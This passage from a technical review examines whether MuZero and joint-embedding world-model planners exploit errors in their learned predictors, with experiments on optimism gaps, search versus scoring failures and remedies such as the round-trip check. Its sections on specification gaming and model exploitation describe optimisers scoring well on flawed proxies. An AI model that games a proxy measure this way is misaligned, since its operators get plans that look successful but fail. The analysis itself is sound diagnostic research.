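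He and his colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 of them, since the cart can only go left or right) and every sequence of 4 actions in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. This trend seemed to get clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

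A sensible agent would never choose many of those sequences, so errors about them might not matter much. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This directly limits planning, because a deeper search won't find a better strategy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because policies hardly differ in reward over 5 steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games and the mismatch was more pronounced.

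To test how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the same tree search in the learned model and in the true one. They guided the search with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior, which weights every action equally, and called the uniform version "free search". They replaced the value network with random rollouts so that good value estimates couldn't make up for a bad model, and capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

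| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree after some training, but far worse than the true model | With enough simulations, beats the policy prior used alone, but gains much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Same as in Cart Pole |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but doesn't beat the policy prior used alone |

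Removing the policy prior hurt planning more in the learned model than in the true one, except in Breakout. Extra simulations didn't quickly make up for the loss, which suggests that the prior does more than save time.

This set-up is a harder test of the learned model than normal play. Random rollouts contain many moves the agent would seldom make, and 128 steps is far more than the 10 used in training. In normal play, with the value network in place, planning did substantially better than the policy prior throughout training, although He and colleagues note that the value network may account for some of the gain.

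### How the policy prior hides errors

MuZero's search formula gives an idea of how strongly the prior restricts the search. Suppose the favoured action has a $Q$ of 0.5, and the policy prior gives a 1% probability to another action, which the search has never tried and which starts at zero. The bonus for trying it grows with the square root of the number of simulations, and it takes about 1,600 simulations to overtake the favoured action. MuZero runs at most 800, so it would never look at this action, and even a wildly wrong prediction about it would do no harm. With a uniform prior over four actions, the search would get to it after about five simulations. (During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root, so it does sometimes try such actions.)

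He and colleagues measured this effect in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. The search stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour and made more accurate predictions with the policy prior than with a uniform prior. The prior keeps the search away from the places where the model is worst, without making the model itself more accurate. It also keeps the search away from any good strategy in those places. MuZero's good play is therefore weak evidence about what an unrestricted search would find in the same model.

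A prior can also come from outside the agent's experience. *PriorZero* (2026) adds a language model's suggestions at the root of the search in UniZero, a MuZero-type agent. In the text adventure Zork, these suggestions helped the search escape repetitive loops. Later in training, they kept what the paper calls "brittle world-model preferences" from dominating the search.

### How much does the search contribute?

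In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off parts of MuZero's search on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, for learning targets only) | 46.7% |
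| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing learning targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training, and only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. In a separate test of trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go, searching at decision time scored 7.4 percentage points higher than no search. Raising the budget from between 10 and 50 simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 points below the baseline.

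Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which expands all actions in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. Since the simulator's transitions are perfect, the problem was the value function, which they suspect makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes. In Sokoban, picking whichever of the five possible actions had the highest predicted value was much worse than following the policy prior without search.

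MuZero's learned model performs best in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search with it matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules, even at 10 seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, the gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found a similar split in a newer test. They trained one agent on each of five games and added a decoder to view the latent states. The agents kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and Pong scores stayed the same, but Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. In Gomoku, the search tree contained illegal positions, such as ones where play continued after somebody had won. The decoded images of these positions were blurry, but the predicted values still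 indicated the right winner for about 10 steps past the end of the game.

They explain MuZero's tolerance of such errors by the way it averages. If $\mu$ is an action's true value and $\delta_j$ the error of the $j$-th prediction, the search uses

$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j$$

In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging hardly helped, apparently because the errors mostly went in one direction, but they were too small to matter. Averaging removes noise but not systematic error, as with the reward errors that Timor and colleagues analysed. Results from He and colleagues suggest that some of MuZero's error is systematic, since it depends on how familiar the actions are.

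Decision-time search matters more in some of MuZero's relatives. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC, 2025) attributes much of TD-MPC2's performance on difficult walking and running tasks to online planning. On these tasks, the planner is much better than the policy network, but it judges its plans with a value function that estimates the weaker policy's returns. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces persistent overestimation of values to this mismatch and finds that the planner amplifies the errors. To correct this, it keeps the learned policy close to behaviour in the stored data. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists several other methods that bring the policy and the planner closer together.

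Learned models can also underestimate a policy's value. Spieler and Behnke used a TD-MPC2 agent that had trained without its planner to evaluate BMPC's much stronger policy on Dog Run. The agent predicted nearly the same value for every episode, and that value was far too low. The errors were much smaller when the agent had trained with its planner, which tries many random actions. This is consistent with what He and colleagues found when they used early models to evaluate later policies.

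### Is any of this specification gaming?

Specification gaming requires a high score, so inaccurate planning alone doesn't qualify. When free search fails in Lunar Lander, the agent scores low. The failure could be model exploitation, but He and colleagues measured the size of the errors, not their direction. Their results therefore don't show whether the search chose a bad plan because the model overestimated its value or missed a good plan because the model underestimated it.

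None of the MuZero experiments described here documents specification gaming. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because in games like Go and Cart Pole a high score is what the researchers wanted. Nothing in MuZero's design would prevent specification gaming, so a MuZero agent should also learn to circle the lagoon in CoastRunners.

### What changes in a joint-embedding planner?

A standard joint-embedding planner's search is closer to He and colleagues' free search than to MuZero's. CEM's starting distribution favours small movements, but nothing steers the search towards actions that were common in the data unless the designers add a learned proposal. V-JEPA 2-AC partly compensates with a hand-set limit on the size of each movement.

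A joint-embedding planner's predictor gets a richer training signal than MuZero's model. Every recorded transition provides a whole embedding as a target, so training also penalises errors about things that never affected reward. The recordings may also cover more behaviour, because many of DINO-WM's are random, while a trained MuZero agent mostly repeats what works. Richer losses could generalise better when data are scarce, but He and colleagues, who suggest this, didn't test it. The evidence from MuZero is not very encouraging. Hamrick and colleagues found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of results. Very large searches hurt Guei and colleagues' agents in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, even though those agents also had a decoder to reconstruct observations.

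The collapse under breadth-first search shouldn't carry over to joint-embedding planners, because it came from a value function and they have none. In the set-ups described earlier, they also predict only 1 to 5 model steps ahead, so errors have less room to build up than over 128 steps in Lunar Lander. The errors on unfamiliar actions are more likely to carry over, since a predictor trained on every recorded transition has still seen only the recorded actions. By analogy with MuZero, its errors should grow as CEM moves away from those actions, but the MuZero experiments can't show by how much, because the training signal, data and horizon are too different.

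## Do joint-embedding planners exploit their own predictors?

Joint-embedding planners exploit their predictors on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The most direct test comes from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has optimised until a network gives a confident wrong answer, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a tabby cat. Tian and colleagues asked whether a planner that optimises actions against its world model ends up with something similar. (There is no attacker here. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study the other case, in which an outsider alters the images.)

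They ran CEM for 30 iterations on the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, with the settings that Maes and colleagues used for Push-T. To see whether more searching improved the plan, they executed the mean of the distribution after every iteration, not just the last, always from the same starting state. They compared the predicted cost $\hat c$, which CEM minimises, with the true cost $c$, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator actually reached. The optimism gap is $c - \hat c$.

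On 148 problems from Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door to reach its goal, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. LeWorldModel's success rate fell much less, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

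They then tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides CEM, they used MPPI, which weights candidates by their cost instead of keeping a fixed number of the best ones. They also added JEPA-WM, a world model from *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the share of problems that the planner solved at some iteration but not with its final plan.

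| World model and task | Lost by CEM | Lost by MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher (a jointed arm) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 8% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

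Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

These percentages probably overstate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans solved it. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point but no more than about 83 in any single iteration, so some plans must switch between success and failure as the search goes on. A more conservative measure is the drop from the best iteration to the last, which is about 25 problems on Wall and about 8 of 200 on Cube.

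### Why more searching can make a plan worse

Write $e(a)$ for the optimism gap of a plan $a$, so that

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) - e(a)$$

A search for low predicted cost $\hat c$ can find plans that really end near the goal or plans whose cost the model underestimates. Early on, the candidates differ a lot in quality, so the search mostly selects for real quality. Later, most of the survivors look good, and the remaining differences are increasingly due to prediction error. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from an iteration. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% at iteration 20.

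Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, estimate how large this effect is in a simple case. If $N$ candidates are about equally good in reality and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost looks better than it is by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000, so adding candidates to a fixed pool increases the gap only slowly. But CEM samples a new pool at each iteration around the highest-scoring candidates from the previous one, so if the model overrates a certain kind of action, the search can keep moving toward such actions.

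### Why the model's predictions didn't reveal the failures

One safeguard would be to check a plan before executing it. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failure as worse than a random success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

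Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other measures of unfamiliarity scored 0.56 and 0.63. All of these measures are computed from the predicted trajectory, which the search has optimised to end near the goal. The goal is an ordinary image, so a plan that appears to reach it also has an ordinary-looking predicted end state. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as a real frame.

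Measures of the actions themselves were slightly more informative. The size of the largest action and the share of actions outside the training range scored 0.61 and 0.63 on Wall, where many failing plans used oversized actions, but neither scored above 0.56 on Cube.

On 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a final plan that failed with an earlier plan that worked. The failing plan always had the lower predicted cost. A model that makes this kind of ranking error is exploitable in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' sense.

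### The mislabelled positions in the Wall data

The result on Wall has another explanation. In the released recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. Its validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contain the same mistake. The failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

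When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that CEM lost fell from 52% to 5%, and CEM's final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems, fine-tuning on the original labels gave a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the corrected labels.

Most of the headline effect depends on a labelling mistake in the data. This is still model exploitation, because the model was wrong about motion and the search found actions that scored well because of that error. But 52% is a bad estimate for a predictor trained on clean data. Four of the seven combinations with large losses are on Wall. Among the nine on other tasks, only three lost more than 8%, all with LeWorldModel on Cube or Reacher. Those three are better evidence that the problem can arise without a labelling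 mistake, although Tian and colleagues traced the cause only on Wall.

### Gradient search on AntMaze

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern in a planner that uses gradients instead of sampling. They studied H-JEPA, a hierarchical planner whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose lowest level chooses a robot's movements. They tested it on a visual version of AntMaze, the task Khassanov used to study DreamerV3, in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze. H-JEPA has no reward model. It takes up to 90 gradient steps to adjust its candidate actions and bring the predicted end state closer to the goal.

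At 720 points where the robot replanned, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted distance to the current subgoal with the distance after execution. The executed distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps but was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the optimism gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The direction of each gradient step shows how this can happen:

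$$-\nabla_a \hat c(a) = -\nabla_a c(a) + \nabla_a e(a)$$

The first term improves the actual outcome, and the second increases the optimism gap. Even if a model is accurate enough to compare two given plans, the second term can be large enough to misdirect the search.

Liu and colleagues tested this by executing eight candidates from each of three sources at 300 saved states. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and executed rankings.

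| Source of the candidates | Rank correlation | Model picked the best of eight | Executed distance of its pick | Mean optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Samples from a learned proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Results of gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model ranked its own optimised plans no better than chance. The cause may be partly harmless, since plans produced by the same kind of search probably have similar predicted costs, which makes them hard to rank even for a decent model. The optimism gap is stronger evidence of exploitation, because it was about nine times larger for optimised plans than for recorded actions.

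The recorded actions also show that a high correlation isn't enough. The model ranked these actions most accurately, but the ones it picked ended up furthest from the subgoal, because nobody had chosen the recorded actions with that subgoal in mind. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that a rank correlation covers all candidates, whereas CEM acts only on those with the lowest costs.

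H-JEPA sometimes chose impossible subgoals. Liu and colleagues translated its top-level subgoals into maze coordinates for tasks that it solved in only some runs. In failed runs, 2.34% of the subgoals lay inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. Both shares are small, but they make it more plausible that some of DreamerV3's imagined reward on AntMaze came from impossible routes. A fixed cost would not have prevented that.

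### Searching over learned actions

A hierarchical planner can also search over macro-actions, vectors that each stand for a longer stretch of movement. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second level of this kind to LeWorldModel, and success on Push-T problems with a goal 50 steps away fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they replaced the planner's subgoals with real future states from the recordings, the same lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time, so the subgoals accounted for much of the failure.

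They then rolled the upper-level model forward in two stages, using either the macro-actions from the recording or those CEM selected. With the recorded macro-actions, the prediction error was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second. With CEM's, it was 0.347 at the first stage and 0.011 at the second. CEM had found macro-actions that looked nearly perfect at the second stage, where the cost applies, but gave poor subgoals at the first.

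Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, show a milder sign of the same problem in LeWorldModel on Push-T. CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, compared with 4.75 for the expert's actions, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. This is a single trace, and a plan that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily worse. Tian and colleagues found that, with this model and task, CEM lost only 8% of the problems it had solved.

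### Failures where the planner should have searched more

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. To separate this cause from scoring errors, Jia and colleagues took problems with a known solution and computed the model's predicted cost for that solution. If this cost was lower than that of every candidate they recorded from CEM, they called it a search failure, because the model scored the solution best but the search missed it. If at least one recorded candidate had a cost equal to or lower than the solution's, they called it a scoring failure.

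On Push-T problems taken from held-out trajectories, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot manipulation tasks, none of DINO-WM's 67 failures were search failures. The known solutions had an average predicted cost of 0.58, although their true cost was zero, while the plans CEM chose had a predicted cost of 0.32. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from the images the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 when they computed it from the model's predictions. Within a single task, the predicted cost was lower for the successful plan than for the failed one in only 25% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

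CEM solved 80 of 90 tasks with V-JEPA 2-AC in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and all ten failures were scoring failures. This is limited evidence, because there were so few failures and a robot that stood still solved 69 of the tasks.

More searching helped where the diagnosis implied it would. When Jia and colleagues quadrupled CEM's population, DINO-WM's successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, they went from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the larger search lowered the predicted cost on nearly every task. JEPA-WM fits the diagnosis less well, because its successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, though that increase could be chance.

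Jia and colleagues also degraded the Push-T models by storing the predictors' weights at lower precision. This turned most of the failures into scoring failures, though the task and planner stayed the same. Whether a planner exploits its model therefore depends on the model's accuracy, not just on CEM or the task.

Their result on Wall seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who classed 19 of DINO-WM's 25 failures there as search failures. Both can be right if the predicted cost is lowest for a direct path through the door that CEM never samples, higher for CEM's failing final plan, and higher still for an earlier plan that worked. More searching would then replace the working plan with the failing one, unless it happened to find the direct path.

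### Is CEM comparatively robust?

According to Tian and colleagues, two earlier papers describe CEM as comparatively robust to model error: the one by Terver and colleagues and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). There is good reason to expect this. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* points out that training a world model only to predict the next state doesn't ensure well-behaved gradients, and CEM doesn't use gradients. CEM also averages the best-scoring action sequences, so an error that affects only one exact sequence has less influence on the final plan.

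Much of the evidence is consistent with this. DINO-WM did far worse when Zhou and colleagues replaced CEM with gradient descent. On Wall, CEM lost fewer problems than MPPI with both world models. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports that CEM beat MPPI and another sampling planner on most tasks when all three searched over ordinary actions with LeWorldModel. In five of its nine combinations in Tian and colleagues' test, CEM lost at most 8% of the problems it had solved.

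The claim is only comparative, though, and it still looks reasonable. On Reacher, CEM failed on nearly half of the problems it had previously solved, and on Metaworld it regularly chose overrated actions. Part of its apparent robustness may also come from imperfect search, since a planner that misses the best-scoring plans will miss some of the overrated ones too.

### How much do the remedies recover?

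The simplest remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range in the training data. This helped on Wall, where the error gave oversized actions better scores, but it slightly lowered success on Cube, where only 3% of actions were outside the range. The failing plans on Cube were sequences of ordinary actions whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan agrees with its predicted result. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small network $g$, trained on real recordings, looks at two consecutive states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then adds a penalty for any mismatch:

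$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert g(\hat z_k, \hat z_{k+1}) - s(a_k)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $a_k$ is a block and $s(a_k)$ is its sum. The weight $\lambda$ is rescaled at every iteration so that the penalty keeps a similar influence on the ranking. The check only has to penalise a failing plan enough more than a working one to reverse the model's mistaken ranking of the two, which it can do without reliably identifying bad plans.

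Tian and colleagues use the sum of the actions because many different blocks of actions lead to the same place. For example, going left then up and going up then left produce end states that look the same. On TwoRoom, a network could recover the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than always guessing their average. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduced the earlier version of this check, which compares individual actions, and reports consistent gains on four world models and six tasks.

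| Remedy (no replanning) | Success on Wall | Success on Cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Twice as many iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Clipping the actions | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Stopping early, at an iteration chosen on other problems | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Penalising disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 | not reported |
| Checking individual actions, as in ACID | 0.64 | 0.71 |
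| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected positions | 0.82 | does not apply |

The disagreement penalty may have done worse than the round-trip check because predictors trained on the same mislabelled positions would tend to make the same error.

The round-trip check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time on these tasks, but it doesn't improve every planner. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, where CEM rarely lost a problem it had solved, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when the check was added. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many problems a planner loses before adding the check.

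Another approach is to start from better candidate actions. Liu and colleagues trained networks on recorded trajectories to propose actions for a given goal, and used H-JEPA's unchanged world model to choose among them. Success on AntMaze rose from 67.6% to 78.7%. Adding five gradient steps and a penalty for moving away from the proposal raised it to 89.1%, with 26 times less computation than the original planner. On one of their models, success was higher with two gradient steps (94.7%) than with twenty (90.7%).

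Like MuZero's policy prior, the proposal network keeps the search near familiar behaviour. It can also make the search unnecessary. On Cube, a single proposal solved every problem without search, so that result is weak evidence about the quality of the world model.

Other methods also keep the search close to the recordings. Caselli and colleagues had CEM search near macro-actions from the training data, which raised success at 50 steps from 38.7% to 48.7%. Success rose to 64.0% when the planner also kept to its first sequence of subgoals. At 75 steps, however, keeping to the first subgoals lowered the constrained search's success from 32.7% to 22.0%.

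On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues got their best results without using the model. They took the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end positions best matched the task, and executed their average. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose one of the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. The averaging method needs to know the goal position of the robot's hand, and placing the hand accounts for most of its advantage over starting CEM's search from the recordings. On Push-T and Wall, where the path has to be precise, averaging did much worse than CEM started from the recordings.

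Pham and Bera combined several of these ideas. Their planner starts from a learned proposal, refines it with gradients and limits the actions. It also compares a numerical description of the predicted end state, such as object positions, with a description of the goal. Average success with LeWorldModel on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. Less model exploitation can't explain all of this gain, because the planner also received information about the goal that CEM didn't have.

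Replanning explains only part of CEM's improvement on Wall, where success was 0.39 without replanning and 0.88 with it. The released replanning procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. The first plan under this procedure already solved 0.54 of the problems, and the second plan raised success from 0.54 to 0.88. Adding the round-trip check to replanning made almost no difference on Wall (0.89). On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success only from 0.64 to 0.70, and adding the check raised it to 0.81. *AdaJEPA* (2026) also replans, but first updates the world model on each new observation.

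Some failures under replanning have a different cause. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, note that a planner may score a plan at its last step but execute only the first part. They found that scoring the executed part instead fixed the failures on Push-T and TwoRoom for planners like LeWorldModel. This mismatch can't explain the losses Tian and colleagues measured without replanning, because they executed each plan in full.

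### How similar is this to the Doom agent?

The Doom policy also had a hand-set scoring rule, and it also did well in the model because the model's dynamics were wrong. In both cases, the score in the model did not show how much optimisation was safe, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature, and Tian and colleagues needed the simulator to find the best iteration. The Wall planner is the closest match to the Doom policy, because its oversized actions exploit one consistent error, much as the Doom policy exploited the model's failure to form fireballs.

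The planners' failures were usually milder. At the lowest temperature, the Doom policy did no better than random play, whereas CEM's final plans still solved 39% of the Wall problems. The Doom policy also learned its exploit during training and used it in every game. A joint-embedding planner starts a new search for each problem, and if it replans, it can detect from the new observation that the agent is still on the wrong side of the wall.

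In most of these failures, the planner misses the goal. The agent stops short of the door or the arm drops the cube in the wrong place, and the cost computed from the real image is high. The real environment does not reward the planner for this, whereas the boat in CoastRunners scored more points by circling. These results are therefore evidence of model exploitation, not of specification gaming, in which the cost computed from the real image would also be low.

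## How well does distance in an embedding measure the task?

Even with a perfect predictor, a joint-embedding planner would depend on its cost function. That function uses a fixed formula to measure the distance between two embeddings, but the trained encoder determines which differences between scenes make the distance large.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cube onto a marked spot. In the goal image, the cube is on the spot and the arm is next to it. Moving the arm by 1 centimetre shifts the embedding by 1 unit. Moving the cube by 1 centimetre shifts it by only 0.1 units, at a right angle to the first shift. The planner squares the distance, so

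$$\text{cost} = (\text{arm error})^2 + 0.01 \times (\text{cube error})^2$$

Plan A puts the arm exactly where the goal image shows it but leaves the cube 3 centimetres from its spot, for a score of 0.09. Plan B puts the cube on its spot but leaves the arm half a centimetre off, for a score of 0.25. The planner picks the plan with the lower score, so it chooses A and leaves the cube in the wrong place, even if it predicts both outcomes perfectly. It would choose B only if B's arm error were below 0.3 centimetres.

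A plan that got both positions right would cost nothing and beat A and B, so the skewed weights do no harm if the search finds an exact match to the goal image. They matter when the planner has to choose among imperfect plans. This is the usual situation, because CEM tries a limited number of action sequences and the goal may lie beyond the planning horizon. (If the encoder ignored the cube entirely, even an unlimited search couldn't tell the perfect plan from A.)

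### A poor measure can fail without being gamed

The skewed weights make the distance a poor measure of the task, whether or not anyone plans with it. If the designer only wants the cube in place, plan A is also a small case of specification gaming, because it scores better than plan B even though B fully succeeds.

A poor measure can also leave a planner stuck at a large distance from the goal, so that it fails without scoring well. Showing gaming requires executing the plan, encoding the resulting image and finding a low distance even though the task failed. In Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tests of DINO-WM, distances computed from real images separated successes from failures, so the measure was good there and the failures came from the predictor.

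### Information that hardly affects the distance

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, studied how LeWorldModel and DINO-WM weight the features of a scene. Rotate the axes of the embedding so that its coordinates $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are uncorrelated across the data. The squared distance to the goal is then a plain sum:

$$\lVert z - z_g \rVert^2 = \sum_j (c_j - c_{g,j})^2$$

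For two images drawn at random, coordinate $j$ contributes $2\lambda_j$ on average to the squared distance between their embeddings, where $\lambda_j$ is the coordinate's variance. Hu and colleagues call this contribution the coordinate's metric leverage. It depends on how much the coordinate varies, regardless of how much the coordinate matters to the task.

They also prove that a linear formula can recover the task state exactly from an embedding whose distances are almost unrelated to that state. In the cube example, multiplying the cube's coordinate by 10 gives its position exactly. But if the two positions vary independently, with the same bell-shaped spread, the correlation between squared embedding distance and squared cube distance is

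$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^{-4}}} \approx 0.01$$

Hu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between distance in the embedding and distance in the simulator's own variables, using 1.12 million pairs of held-out frames per task. In Push-T, these variables include the positions of the agent and the block and the block's angle. For LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube. Yet a linear formula recovered each of the cube's three coordinates from the same embeddings with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

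Their remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training loss that rewards correlation between the two kinds of distance. As a control, they used the same simulator variables to train another model, but with the aim of making those variables easy to read from the embedding. The success rates below are for iCEM, a refined version of CEM, averaged over five search budgets and two training runs.

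| Task | Alignment: LeWorldModel | Alignment: control | Alignment: SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | Success: control | Success: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

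TwoRoom is the best evidence that distance matters separately from information, since only SCALE improved alignment there and only SCALE improved success by much. Push-T is evidence against this, since the control did slightly better than SCALE there even though the control's alignment hardly changed. With ordinary CEM at the largest budget, LeWorldModel solved 92.3% of Push-T problems despite an alignment of 0.13, while DINO-WM solved 74.8% with an alignment of 0.70. DINO-WM's predictions on Push-T were much less accurate, which probably explains part of the gap in success.

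The alignment score is also a rough guide to what a planner needs. Most random pairs of frames are far apart, whereas a planner close to its goal has to compare small differences. The score depends, too, on which variables the researchers chose. For Cube, six of the nine variables describe the gripper and three describe the cube. SCALE also reduced prediction error on all five tasks, by up to 21%, so its gains may not come entirely from better distances. Together, these results are evidence that embedding distance measures the task poorly, but they aren't evidence of gaming because they don't show that failed episodes ended at a low distance.

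### Does distance rank plans correctly?

A planner compares plans that start from the same state. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how well LeWorldModel ranks such plans on Push-T. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they drew 64 random action sequences and ranked them by the model's predicted distance to the goal. They then executed the same sequences in the simulator and ranked them by the true final state's distance from the goal state. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28.

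A version called DA-LeWM adds two small networks during training. One infers the recorded action from a pair of successive embeddings, and the other infers it from the current embedding and the goal's. The planner doesn't use these networks, but training them changes the encoder. The correlation rose to 0.41, and success on Push-T rose from 49.3% to 92.7%. Linear formulas recovered state and actions from the embeddings about as well as before.

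That jump is less impressive than it looks, because both models had trained for only one pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Ranking doesn't explain the whole jump, because a version with only the first extra network had a correlation of 0.42, slightly higher than DA-LeWM's, but solved only 64.0% of the problems. Wang and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

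They also measured the correlation as CEM narrowed its search, this time on 15 pairs. For LeWorldModel, the correlation fell from 0.40 among the initial random plans to 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final best plans. DA-LeWM started higher, at 0.54, but ended at −0.01. Training on actions therefore helped the planner pick a rough direction but not choose among the final plans.

Their analysis gives a reason to expect this. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the true distances of two plans from the goal. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and each predicted end state is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The planner is certain to rank plan $i$ ahead of plan $j$ only if

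$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\varepsilon$$

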